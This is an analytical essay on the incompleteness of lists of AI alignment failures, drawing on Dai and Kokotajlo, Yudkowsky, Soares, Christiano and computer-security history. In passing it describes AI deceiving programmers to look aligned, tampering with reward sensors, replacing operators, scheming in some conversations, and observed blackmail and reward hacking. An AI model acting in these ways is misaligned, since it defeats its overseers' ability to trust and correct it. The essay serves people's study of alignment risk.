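# Unknown Unknowns and the Incompleteness of Lists of AI Alignment Failures

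## Lists of alignment failures and what can be missing from them

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. This is separate from making the system capable, because a capable system can skillfully pursue the wrong goal. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a small experiment in which researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese somewhere in the top right area. When they put it elsewhere, the network went past the cheese to the top right corner. It had learned a goal that worked well in training but that none of the researchers wanted.

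An alignment failure occurs when an AI system's goals or training lead it to pursue or do something its makers did not intend. If a user deliberately turns an obedient system to a bad end, that is misuse, which is a different problem. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI* that developers have already seen obsessions, sycophancy, laziness, deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking the software environment. A failure mode is a distinct way in which alignment can fail. In one such mode, which the maze network illustrates, a system learns a stand-in for the goal it should have learned.

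Most of these failures are nuisances, but writers worry that some could end in catastrophe, which they define differently. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, defines a catastrophe as something that would "radically worsen the course of events" for the United States or the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the subject, means the death of literally everyone, and he counts alignment as solved if there are any survivors. He says he would accept any AI that could do the job he wants done with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

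Arguments that catastrophe is likely are often disjunctive, meaning they hold that an outcome is likely because any one of several routes is enough to bring it about. A traveller with an early flight, for example, can miss it by oversleeping, forgetting their passport, or having their train cancelled. Suppose there are ten such independent mishaps, each with a one in twenty chance of happening. The traveller catches the flight only if none of them happens, which has a probability of 0.95^10, or about 0.60. So they miss the flight about four times in ten, even though each mishap is unlikely.

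Anyone who argues this way needs a list of routes, and so does anyone who wants to check a system for faults before using it. Either list may be incomplete. The traveller who has dealt with all ten mishaps may still discover that the flight leaves from the city's other airport. A known unknown is a possibility that somebody has named but nobody has settled, such as whether the train will run, while an unknown unknown is one that nobody has thought of.

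### Dai's list and Yudkowsky's

*The Main Sources of AI Risk?* (2019), by Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo, began as a list by Dai alone. Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, posted it early in 2019 after a couple of hours' work, because there were by then too many causes of AI risk to keep in mind. He wanted a list such that, if nothing on it happened, people could say they had mostly eliminated AI risk as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. He limited the list to the main sources "that we know about" and qualified the conclusion with "at least as far as we can determine". He closed by asking whether he had missed anything important.

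The first version had 26 numbered entries. Some describe the state of the world, such as too little time for safety work or too little global coordination. Others describe technical failures, such as a system learning the wrong goals, or a system that seemed safe becoming unsafe when its circumstances change. Several concern philosophy, including the possibility that an AI does wrong inside its own reasoning by simulating minds that can suffer. As an example of design and coding errors, Dai describes a programmer who accidentally puts a minus sign in front of the utility function, the formula that scores outcomes for the AI. Dai said he meant to stress how disjunctive AI risk is, but he warned that his entries were not fully disjunctive, because some are causes or subcategories of others. He had mostly given an item its own number when he wanted it to stand out.

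Then come the dated additions. Dai added four entries on 13 June 2019, three of them from readers' comments. Kokotajlo, who had offered to keep the list up, became co-author in January 2020, and five more entries followed:

- in February 2020, AI systems that commit themselves too early to some course of action, or hesitate when they should not;
- in March 2020, "demons in imperfect search", a relative of the inner optimizer, which is a goal-seeking process that arises unplanned inside a trained system;
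- in October 2020, persuasion tools that ruin people's collective ability to work out what is true;
- in August 2021, two entries on technology that puts the means of mass destruction into many hands.

That makes 35, and the dated additions stop there. Kokotajlo reported that having his name on the post had not motivated him, and that he had done nothing like the "thorough encyclopedic accounting" he once envisioned. When a reader later offered to build a website for the list, he replied that the next step was to find a format other than a list, maybe a gigantic Venn diagram. The length of such a list in a given year depends at least as much on its keepers' spare time as on the number of ways AI can go wrong, so the lack of dated additions after 2021 doesn't show that people stopped thinking of failures.

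Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) has 43 numbered items, and he calls it a poorly organized list of individual rants. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human thinking.) In items 1 to 9 he argues that the alignment problem is lethal and can't be avoided by building only weak systems. Items 10 to 36 cover technical difficulties. Six are about the shift from safe training conditions to dangerous real ones, nine about getting the intended goals into a system, nine about finding out what goes on inside it, and three about schemes he thinks unworkable, such as playing several AIs off against each other. In items 37 to 43 he criticizes the field of AI safety.

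The 43 items therefore contain considerably fewer than 43 failure modes. Item 4 is a claim about the world, that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI because the hardware is everywhere. Item 42 is a complaint that there is no plan. Item 18 does describe a complete failure mode, in which a system that seeks high reward can also get it by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the human operators who generate the reward signal.

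Some of the items bear on whether the list is complete. In item 3 Yudkowsky argues that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try, since a failure at a dangerous level of intelligence leaves nobody to try again. He adds that this is lethal partly because "no authority is here to tell us a list of what exactly is 'key'". In item 41 he writes that it is "guaranteed that some of my analysis is mistaken", though not necessarily in a hopeful direction. This concerns mistakes in existing entries rather than missing ones. His guess in item 13 about how many problems will appear only late comes closer to predicting missing entries. He also says that he wrote the list because nobody else had, which he takes as a bad sign. He thinks that in a world on course to survive, plenty of people would be suggesting lethal problems as a normal part of the work.

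An omission matters more for Dai's list than for Yudkowsky's. Dai wanted his list to support an all-clear, which a single serious omission would undermine. Yudkowsky wanted to show that the problem is too hard for the available methods, and an incomplete list can show this as long as its entries are correct.

### Lists in 2025 and 2026

One reader of Dai's post suggested an entry for "something we haven't thought of". Dai and Kokotajlo never added it, but Kokotajlo's own list of April 2025 has such an entry. His *AI Goals Forecast* gives six hypotheses about what goals would form in Agent-3, an imagined AI system that can do the full work of a research engineer. The system might follow the written specification its company trains it on, the intentions its developers had behind the specification, or a distorted version of either. It might seek reinforcement itself, meaning high scores in training,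 or some proxy that went along with high scores, as the maze network learned to seek the corner. The sixth hypothesis, "other goals", covers anything not on the list, and Kokotajlo calls it the catchall.

He and two colleagues then each estimated the chance that each hypothesis would feature prominently in the true account of the system's goals. The estimates can sum to more than 100 per cent because several hypotheses can be true at once. For "other", the three gave 50, 90 and 50 per cent.

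This is probably weaker evidence than it looks that much of the answer is missing from the list, because Kokotajlo also puts several specific ideas under the sixth heading. An AI might absorb its goals from science fiction in its training text, reason its way to a moral view of its own, converge with all other smart minds on an objective morality, or end up with whatever goal is simplest. Some of these are testable. Nobody in the table gives a separate figure for goals that no one has imagined, and Kokotajlo notes that for most specific "other" goals, it is hard to explain plausibly how an AI would come to have them.

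The catch-all reappears in two 2026 documents that cover more than alignment. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* sorts bad outcomes into five families: catastrophic misuse, misalignment with loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess", which the essayist describes as a combination of "none of the above" and "all of the above". The essayist guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, it will be in this last way. In the essay's example, roughly, job losses turn the public against AI, and the building of datacentres slows. Terrorists use AI in an attack, and the American government restricts new models to the laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme, and one side, believing it has a temporary lead, strikes first. Each of these events is a familiar worry and the surprise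 is in how they combine, so the example fits "all of the above" much better than "none of the above".

Amodei's essay also has five headings. Only the first, autonomy risks, is about alignment. The last is "indirect effects", and he says there may be other risks he has not considered. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he expects "unknown unknowns" even after society has built defences against economic disruption.

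At the other extreme, Globaia's *Failure-mode taxonomy* (2026) lists 53 failure modes in eight categories and grades the strength of the evidence for each. It adds that modes from different categories can combine into risks that could not be predicted from either mode alone. If that is right, the list understates the number of possible failures, since 53 modes form up to 1,378 pairs, as well as larger combinations.

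### Three ways to be missing

The simplest kind of gap is an omission, where somebody already knew of a failure but the list leaves it out. William Saunders commented on Dai's list that one could solve alignment for one person and one AI and still fail to solve it for many people and many AIs. He thought the researcher Andrew Critch had already discussed this, and he linked to one of Critch's papers. Under the paper's approach, AIs that negotiate on people's behalf might split control of the future according to whose beliefs prove most accurate, which may not be what the people want. Dai said he had not noticed the paper until then, and he added the entry. Some omissions are deliberate. Yudkowsky assumes that his readers already accept orthogonality (an AI can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal) and instrumental convergence (most goals make it useful to gain power and resources),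 so he doesn't list them as separate items. Omissions are easy to repair by asking more people or merging lists.

An unforeseen mechanism is harder to judge. In this case, a broad heading on the list covers the failure, but nobody foresaw how it would come about. Michael Cohen raised something close to this about Dai's third entry, "misspecified or incorrectly learned goals/values". He imagined an indestructible magic box that printed the true amount of good in the world on a screen. The goal would then be specified beyond reproach, but we still would not know how to build an agent that raised the number rather than one that seized control and tampered with the cameras aimed at the screen. Cohen asked whether the third entry was supposed to include this problem. Dai was not sure whether he had meant it to, and he gave the problem its own entry.

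In that exchange, the man who wrote the heading could not say what it covered. Kokotajlo had the same trouble with the February 2020 entry on premature commitments, which he judged "mostly but not entirely covered" by two existing entries. It also arises in deciding whether an older heading had already covered the failures that have surprised AI researchers in real systems.

The third possibility is that a failure is missing because nobody has the concept needed to describe it, even under a broad heading. No present-day example can be given, since giving one requires having the concept. Yudkowsky's item 36 offers an illustration, although he uses it to argue that people could not keep a superintelligence safely confined. Somebody in the thirteenth century who saw the design of an air conditioner would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design exploits regularities of nature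 unknown to them. Many people from that century could work carefully on a long list of what the machine might do to a room and still leave out cooling it. Pooling more lists from the same century would not help much, but learning physics or watching a working machine would.

An omission is not an unknown unknown, because somebody already knew about the failure that the list left out. A failure is always an unknown unknown if nobody had the concept needed to describe it. If a failure fits under a listed heading but happens through an unforeseen mechanism, the heading was known and the mechanism was not. Whether it counts as an unknown unknown then depends on how finely you think a list should divide failures.

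### The problem of grain

A list of alignment failures can cover every case with a single entry, "the AI does what its makers do not want," but an engineer can't learn from it what to look for. Making the list more useful means replacing broad entries with narrower ones, and each replacement may leave out some failures that the broad entry covered. An engineer can act on a detailed inventory, such as one that includes flipped signs in the reward code, but can't tell from the inventory what it leaves out.

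The number of entries in a list doesn't show how much the list covers, because authors choose how finely to divide failures to suit their own purposes. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* (2026) has three categories of misalignment, Kokotajlo has six hypotheses, and Dai ended with 35 entries. A commenter on Dai's list, who had made his own classification, thought there were around a hundred failure modes that people could imagine, "and obviously some unimaginable". These authors need not disagree about anything, since a hundred modes could fit within three categories without either list containing an idea that the other lacks.

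*Threat Model Literature Review* credits one account of power-seeking AI with covering many other threat models, but notes that this breadth could also be a weakness because specificity is important. The review also criticizes the account for not explaining how such systems come about, which makes it hard to come up with concrete research questions.

Amodei defends coarse descriptions of failure. He argues that we do not need "a specific narrow story" for how things go wrong, because the combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability is plausible and is already a recipe for danger. This seems a sound reason for concern, and a surprise about the mechanism would not refute it. But it gives testers nothing specific to test, and Amodei also supplies narrow stories. In one, an AI concludes that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat all other players, meaning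 the rest of humanity.

Dividing cases by two yes-or-no questions gives a logically complete list with a little more content than the one-item list. Does the objective that the makers train on express what they want? Does the trained system pursue that objective? If both answers are yes, the system pursues what its makers want, so any system that does not must get at least one no. Researchers call a no to the first question outer misalignment and a no to the second inner misalignment. *A misalignment taxonomy* lists seven entries under these two headings, five inner and two outer. One is "precocious" misalignment, in which a half-formed optimizer inside the system is already misaligned partway through training. Although the two headings cover every case by logic, the seven entries are an inventory of cases, and an eighth could turn up without contradicting anything.

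Even the logical division is exhaustive only if its questions make sense. "What the makers want" assumes that they all want the same thing, but Kokotajlo points out that such a project will have hundreds of employees and asks whose intentions are meant. "The objective that the system pursues" assumes one stable objective. He and his colleagues think it 80 to 90 per cent likely that systems following different goals in different circumstances will feature prominently. For such a system, the answer to a question can be yes in the laboratory and no outside it. One can ask the questions separately for every circumstance, but then somebody has to make an inventory of the circumstances, which may also be incomplete.

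Adding a catch-all entry such as "other failures" makes any list of alignment failures formally exhaustive, because the entry covers whatever the list leaves out. But it does not identify any of the missing failures.

### When a failure counts as unlisted

Headings can be interpreted broadly, so a dispute about whether a list "covered" a failure may never be settled. It is more useful to ask whether the list would have led a careful reader to test for the failure or guard against it. A failure is listed if a published list names it specifically enough to have that effect, and unlisted otherwise.

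The flipped sign was on Dai's list, because a careful reader of the coding-errors entry would check the sign of the reward before a training run. When Kokotajlo proposed a real anecdote to go with the entry, a post by OpenAI about adjusting its language model GPT-2, he was illustrating a failure the entry already covered. By the standard just given, tampering with the cameras was not on the first version of the list in early 2019. The only candidate was the entry on wrong goals, and Dai himself could not say whether it applied, so a reader could hardly have derived a test from it. It is arguable whether the later entry, "inability to specify any 'real-world' goal", would have been enough. A reader of Yudkowsky's item 18 in 2022 would certainly have known to watch for tampering.

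Whether a failure was missing should therefore be judged against a particular list at a particular date, or against all the lists published by then if the question is what the whole field had missed. The judgment assumes a careful reader who knows only what the field knew at the time, because hindsight makes headings look broader than they were. After an accident, almost anyone can find an old entry that it falls under. A fairer check is to look at what tests people wrote from that entry before the accident, or to give the list to someone who hasn't heard of the accident and see what tests they propose.

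A failure counts as guarded against only if a precaution targets that failure in particular. An engineer who gives a system no internet access may prevent dozens of failures that nobody had imagined, and those failures remain unlisted even though the precaution worked.

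## Whether the listed failures give a lower bound on the risk

Suppose somebody estimates how likely each failure on a list of alignment failures is to cause a catastrophe, and combines the estimates into a single figure. That figure may seem to be a lower bound on the true risk, because failures that nobody has thought of could add to the risk and it is hard to see how they could reduce it. *P(doom|AGI) is high*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this argument. The essayist thinks that once AI is superhuman, doom is the default unless people patch "every possible exploit, loophole or unknown" that could cause a catastrophe.

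The argument needs four premises:

1. One failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.
2. The list is incomplete.
3. An unlisted failure could strike even if people avoided every listed one.
4. The estimate for the listed failures already allows for everything that might prevent them.

The assumption that the list is incomplete is the easiest of these to defend, but the conclusion depends just as much on how the estimate accounts for prevention. If the estimate leaves out something that would prevent the listed failures, it overstates the risk from them, and the true total risk can be lower than the estimate even if many failures are missing from the list.

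### Whether one failure is enough

Most alignment failures so far have been nuisances, so the premise can only be about failures in systems powerful enough to do great harm. People dispute it even for those. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the chance of ruin above 90 per cent. The commenter titotal objected that Soares had treated it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without stating this as a premise. Titotal added that an AI could do things people don't want without causing human extinction.

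Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is much weaker than people suppose. One of his examples was Go, where about a year passed between an AI's first win over a human professional and a professional's last win over the best AI. This is good evidence about a game with fixed rules and unlimited practice. Bensinger called it a strong hint, but not proof, that the same holds for work in the physical sciences.

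*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026), a LessWrong essay, raises a different doubt. Language models can take on many characters, so a superintelligent one might behave well in most conversations and scheme in a few. If it schemed in one in ten conversations, the essayist expects a war between copies of the model, which humanity might not survive. But if the share were small enough, he thinks the problem would be more like law enforcement, because people have some experience of building reliable institutions out of unreliable members.

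The premise becomes true by definition if the list contains only failures that end in catastrophe. The estimator then has to multiply the chance that each failure occurs by the chance that it ends in catastrophe if it does. A failure with a 10 per cent chance of occurring and a 50 per cent chance of being catastrophic counts for 5 per cent, and omitting the second number would double that estimate.

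### Whether an unlisted failure would still strike

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) gives evidence that Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is incomplete. Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, listed ten difficulties off the top of his head from the center's report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. He considered them as serious as the twenty or so technical difficulties in Yudkowsky's list and thought that about half of the ten overlapped with it. In one of them, an AI's bad actions have no recognisable consequences for many years, and by then the world may be too complex for anyone to judge the actions.

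So Yudkowsky's list left out roughly five serious difficulties that a colleague in the same small field could easily name. Merging the two lists would fix these omissions, and the size of the overlap between the two lists is one clue to how much the merged list would still leave out.

A missing failure adds to the risk only if it could still happen after people have avoided the listed ones, and that depends on how they avoided them. If they patched the listed failures one at a time, the unlisted ones remain. But Alex Lawsen, who describes himself as not an alignment researcher, says in *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'* (2022) that solving alignment doesn't mean anticipating and patching every problem, though he accepts that many will appear late. A general method that gave systems the goals their makers intended would remove listed and unlisted failures together.

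People might also avoid the listed failures because nobody builds a dangerous system, either because the science stalls or because governments ban the research. Unlisted failures could not cause a catastrophe in those worlds either. The unlisted remainder is the probability of catastrophe through failure modes on no list, given that people have avoided the listed ones, so it averages over worlds with and without dangerous AI. If half of these worlds contain no dangerous AI, a remainder of 20 per cent means a 40 per cent chance of an unlisted catastrophe in the other half. Anyone who finds 40 per cent too high for that half should lower their estimate of the remainder.

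### The formula and an example

The total risk has two parts:

**Total risk = P(a listed failure) + P(an unlisted failure and no listed one)**

Here "failure" means a failure that causes a catastrophe. The total risk is the probability of at least one listed failure plus the probability that an unlisted failure occurs without any listed one, so futures with both are counted only once. The second probability equals the probability of no listed failure multiplied by the probability of an unlisted failure given that no listed one occurs.

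If ten independent listed failures each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding all ten catastrophes is 59.9 per cent, so the listed risk is 40.1 per cent. If unlisted failures have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, they add risk only in the 59.9 per cent of futures where no listed failure causes one. They therefore add 12.0 percentage points, and the total risk is 52.1 per cent. In this example, the listed risk is a lower bound on the total.

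Suppose there may also be an unlisted solution, such as a training method that nobody has yet imagined, that would prevent all of these catastrophes. If it has a 30 per cent chance of arriving in time, regardless of what else happens, the total risk is 0.7 × 52.1, or 36.5 per cent. That is lower than the 40.1 per cent estimated from the list alone, even though the list omitted real failures. The solution and the missing failures offset each other when the solution has a probability of about 23 per cent, since 0.77 × 52.1 is 40.1.

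If the 5 per cent figures already account for the possible solution, multiplying by 0.7 would count it twice, and 40.1 per cent is a lower bound.

### What the estimate already allows for

Someone estimating the danger of a particular failure can ask whether the known precautions against it would work, but not whether a precaution nobody has invented would. They can still lower every estimate a little because unforeseen solutions sometimes appear, but a forecaster who does this will probably also raise the estimates to allow for unforeseen failures. The total then already includes some of the risk from unlisted failures, and adding all of that risk would count part of it twice. The lower-bound argument works only if the estimates allow fully for unforeseen solutions and not at all for unforeseen failures, and few people would produce such estimates unless they set out to.

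A list of ways to survive leads to the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could come through:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
- people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

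Any one of the four survival stories is enough to prevent disaster. The paper compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where a disaster has to pass through a hole in every slice. It estimates the chance of survival by taking the stories in order and assigning each a probability of success, given that the earlier ones have failed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each story has a one-in-three chance of coming true if the earlier ones have failed. The risk is then (2/3)^4, or about 20 per cent. But Cappelen and colleagues call their four stories the main paths, so there may be others, and a fifth with the same chance would cut the risk to about 13 per cent. A reader of this list could therefore call 20 per cent an upper bound, while a reader of the ten failures calls 40.1 per cent a lower bound. These bounds can't both be correct. Each reader has allowed for the possibilities missing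 from their own list but ignored those missing from the other.

More people have written lists of failures than lists of ways to survive. Cappelen and colleagues observe that much of the literature emphasizes stories of destruction, and Christiano says that Yudkowsky's list does not engage meaningfully with the most serious hopes for solving alignment. He grants that this may not be its purpose, but thinks it matters a good deal to anyone estimating the probability of doom. He also thinks Yudkowsky treats AI and researchers unequally, allowing that a future AI may find some way to cause trouble that nobody can now specify, but often attacking one particular version of a research project when future researchers could choose another.

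*How hard a problem is alignment* reports that its author's probability of doom fell over about five years, partly because language models turned out easier to align than he had feared. But he now thinks the main reason may be that he and others were deliberately thinking up everything that could go wrong, and he had not allowed for this when he judged how likely doom was. He still recommends planning for the worst, but objects to using the planner's assumptions as a forecast, much as a fire inspector should not estimate how many houses will burn down from the fires he imagines at work.

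This is one person's account of why he changed his mind. It is plausible, but looking for reasons to worry doesn't make those reasons false. Another habit may make lists understate the risk. Christiano says that even people who think about AI accidents tend to turn to risks that sound realistic and "less sci fi", and he considers those risks much less likely to threaten humanity's existence. People who want others to take them seriously may leave the strangest and worst failures off their lists.

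### Overlapping entries and high estimates

An estimate can also be too high because it counts the same catastrophe several times. Adding up ten entries at 5 per cent each gives 50 per cent, compared with 40.1 per cent if the failures are independent. The error grows with the length of the list. Thirty-five entries at 5 per cent, the length of Dai and Kokotajlo's list, would add up to 175 per cent, which is impossible. Treating them as independent gives 83 per cent, but that figure is no more reliable, because the entries overlap, as Dai warned.

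Suppose the ten failures in the example are really five, each listed twice, perhaps once as a flaw in training and once as the bad behaviour it produces. The listed risk is then 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6 per cent. Including a 20 per cent risk from unlisted failures raises the total to 38.1 per cent, which is still less than the 40.1 per cent calculated for ten separate failures. The supposed lower bound is therefore higher than the total risk, even though there are no unlisted solutions.

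To avoid counting the same failure twice, the estimator can use the method that Cappelen and colleagues apply to survival stories, and estimate the probability of each failure assuming that none of those listed before it has happened. A second description of the same failure then gets a probability near zero.

The higher the estimated risk from listed failures, the less the unlisted remainder can add, because the remainder applies only to futures in which none of the listed failures happens. The table keeps the remainder at 20 per cent and shows how likely an unlisted solution would have to be to cancel out the remainder.

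| Risk from listed failures | Total with a 20% remainder | Points added | Chance of an unlisted solution that cancels the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 18 | 64% |
| 40.1% | 52.1% | 12.0 | 23% |
| 90% | 92% | 2 | 2% |

Somebody who starts with a risk estimate of 10 per cent has good reason to worry about failures missing from the list, and only a very likely unforeseen solution would offset them. For somebody who starts at 90 per cent, missing failures hardly change the total, and even a remote chance of an unforeseen solution cancels them. The remainder takes away a fifth of the chance of survival in every row, but at 90 per cent that chance only falls from 10 per cent to 8.

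### Soares's disjunctive model

Soares's view belongs in the last row, or below it. He wrote his post for people who thought he was predicting an unlikely chain of disasters. He believes that ruin is the default and that survival requires many things to go right, which he sorts into three groups. First, the world must allow somebody to use AI in a way that prevents the world's destruction, and a leading organization must know of such a way and have time to carry it out. Second, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment well enough. Third, the organizations that get there first must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, notice warning signs, and keep the technology from leaking. A failure at any of these points could be enough for ruin, so the argument is disjunctive.

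He does not multiply the chances together as if they were independent. He says the requirements can trade off against each other, since a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organization. He also points out that they depend on how competent humanity is, so a world that could solve one of these problems could probably solve the others.

Suppose humanity must clear ten hurdles to survive, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is competent. If it is competent, it clears each hurdle with a probability of 99 per cent, and otherwise with a probability of 50 per cent. Its chance of survival is then 9.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the worlds in which humanity is competent. The overall chance of clearing any single hurdle is 54.9 per cent, and multiplying ten of these together would wrongly give about a quarter of one per cent. Ten more hurdles of the same kind would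 lower the correct figure only to 8.2 per cent. Soares similarly writes that no number of extra problems can push his estimate of survival below the probability that he is wrong about humanity's competence. So a missing failure adds much less to a model like this than it would to a list of independent failures.

One of his technical requirements is that researchers notice "every single lethal problem" early enough to solve it. His model therefore already includes unlisted failures, as problems that researchers don't see in time. Adding extra risk for them to his 90 per cent would count them twice.

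Soares also allows that people might avoid the alignment problem by copying human brains into computers before AGI arrives, and he leaves some probability for his whole model being "way off-base for some reason". A commenter, RAB, objected that he had left out the possibility of a serious accident that frightens the world into a huge effort. Soares had already considered this possibility and given it a low probability. He called the hope that such a warning would wake people up wishful thinking, citing the American government's response to COVID. Readers who think governments would respond better to an AI accident than to the pandemic should give it a higher probability, which will make their total estimate of the risk lower than his.

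### Problems that appear only after deception

Item 13 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is about problems of superintelligence that will not appear on their own in systems too weak to be dangerous. His example is a system that changes its outward behaviour to look aligned and deceive its programmers. Knowing nothing else, he guesses that this deception is about the median alignment problem in order of appearance, which would mean that about half of the problems first appear after it does.

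The "about half" comes entirely from the guess that deception is in the middle. Someone who hears one song through the door of a concert hall can likewise guess that half the concert is still to come, but the guess is reasonable only because they have no information either way. If there are twenty problems and deception is equally likely to have any place among them, then on average nine or ten come after it, but there is a one-in-four chance that four or fewer do, and the same chance that fifteen or more do.

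Deception also isn't a problem picked at random. Writers worried about it long before any system was capable of it, which could bias the guess in either direction. If people tend to foresee the problems that appear early, because those are closest to what they already know, more than half of the problems are still to come. But if deception caught their attention because only a sophisticated system could manage it, it may be one of the late problems, with fewer than half still to come.

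Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require half of the problems to appear after deception, because a single lethal one would be enough. With twenty problems in random order, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one appears after deception. A problem that appears late can also be listed in advance. In item 14, for example, he describes an AI with a real option to kill and replace its programmers, which he thinks may first appear only in fully dangerous conditions. His point in item 13 is that researchers cannot count on seeing the later problems in weak systems. They would have to forecast them all, produce them deliberately in the laboratory, and find solutions there that still work when the problems arise naturally, which he says "sounds possibly kinda hard".

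Christiano replies that researchers can study deception in advance, and events have supported him. Amodei counts deception among the behaviours that developers have already seen, in systems that could not have killed anybody. Christiano also argues that the later problems make little difference to the overall chance of success. Failing to solve deception would kill everybody regardless of the later problems, and solving it would let researchers study those problems because systems would no longer be hiding them.

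This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the late appearance of problems further reduces the chance of success. That chance is the chance of solving deception multiplied by the chance of then solving the later problems. Hidden problems do not reduce the first, and they are no longer hidden by the time the second matters. But the second may still be low, and the reply gives no reason to think that the later problems are few or easy.

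It also assumes that a solution to deception keeps working. In item 12, Yudkowsky warns that problems patched in one system may come back in more capable ones. Lawsen worries similarly about plans in which a partly aligned AI helps with the next stage of alignment. He calls it "fragile at best" to hope that a strategy which eventually fails will first produce a system able to repair that failure.

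If more problems appear later, researchers need to be able to try again when a solution fails, so each problem has to appear first in a form that they survive. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment must be right on the first critical try, but he disagrees that this prevents people from learning by trial and error beforehand, and he expects a good deal of it. Researchers could not learn this way about a problem of the kind in Yudkowsky's item 14, which appears only when the system really can defeat its makers.

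Finally, there has to be enough time to solve the problems. *How hard a problem is alignment* describes one that researchers dealt with quickly. In February 2025 researchers reported that training a language model to write insecure code could make it malicious in general, and by June three papers had explained the effect and shown how to reverse it. That took four months, with large teams working on models they could safely retrain. If ten later problems took four months each and had to be solved one after another, they would take more than three years. Soares contrasts a leading organization far enough ahead to have three years to work out alignment after reaching AGI with one that has six months. Three years would be enough for nine of the ten problems, and six months for one.

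Several teams could solve the problems faster by working on different ones at the same time, but only if the problems appear early enough to divide among them. Christiano expects developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually increases, with no drastic jump between safe systems and dangerous ones. In item 15 of his list, Yudkowsky expects fast gains that cause many problems to appear at about the same time. If he is right, the researchers who have just solved deception will have to solve most of the later problems at once, in systems that are already dangerous.

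## What computer security shows about unforeseen kinds of attack

People who protect computers have been listing dangers for more than fifty years, and others have kept finding attack classes that were on nobody's list. An attack class is a general kind of attack, as opposed to one flaw in one program. This history is a long test of whether experts can list in advance everything that could go wrong, although writers on AI disagree about how much of it applies to AI.

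### Security as a negative requirement

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), say that a secure system has to prevent all unauthorized use of information, which they call "a negative kind of requirement". For example, an airline might let its reservation agents make and cancel bookings but not print a list of all the passengers. A tester can quickly confirm that an agent can cancel a booking. To confirm that an agent can't get the list, the tester has to rule out every way of getting it, including through a colleague's account or a crash that displays the contents of the computer's memory. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that it is hard to prove a system secure, because its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

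Alignment also includes a negative requirement, that an AI system do nothing its makers would object to. A company can check that the system writes working code by running the code, but no finite set of trials can establish that the system will never do something its makers would object to.

Saltzer and Schroeder point out that mistakes that allow forbidden access go unnoticed in normal use, because normal users don't attempt it. Experts who deliberately attacked a large number of general-purpose systems found that users could get at information they weren't allowed to see in every system, including those whose designers had made security an important aim. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that concentrating on protections that are logically impossible to defeat could lead to false confidence in the system as a whole. Twenty years later, the most famous new class of attack of the 1990s got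 around protections of this kind.

### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the computer security writer Schneier describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held a card to fill in with an address so that the company could post the ants. His friend was surprised that you could get ants by post, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He says that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail.

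In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist, Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of thinking about security. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks, including strange and clever ones, and blocking each of them. Someone with security mindset also looks for assumptions that the defence could do without.

His main example is a computer that keeps a file of its users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid imagines somebody reading the file, so they hide it in a specially protected part of the disk. Then they imagine somebody finding it anyway, so they encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so an attacker may be able to steal the key too, or trick the computer into decrypting the file. The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password,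 which is the result of a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they type and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets nothing that the computer would accept as a password.

The philanthropist thinks that hiding a file and a key must be safer than hiding the file alone, and the professional asks why she doesn't hide seven keys. If an attacker had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. But an attacker who has found two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, which would expose the other five as well. If there is a 2 per cent chance that such a way exists, the risk is at least 2 per cent however many keys there are. Each new hiding place also needs new code, which may contain the flaw that lets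 the attacker in.

Storing passwords as hashes protects them against anyone who reads the file, by any route, including routes that nobody has imagined. Removing an assumption, such as that the file will stay secret, protects a system from every attack that relied on it, so the defender doesn't need the complete list of attacks that blocking them one at a time would require. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI that might improve itself overnight while nobody is watching. He thinks developers should build a system that suspends itself after a set amount of improvement, so that a wrong guess about how fast it might improve does no harm.

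A security design that stops relying on one assumption still relies on others. A former security consultant, commenting on *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017), listed seven ways in which the standard system of hashed passwords still fails. For example, users choose terrible passwords, and malicious software records what they type. Most websites also still have users send the password itself to the server, which briefly holds it in memory, where it can leak. The consultant described ways for users to prove that they know a password without sending it, and complained that hardly anybody uses them.

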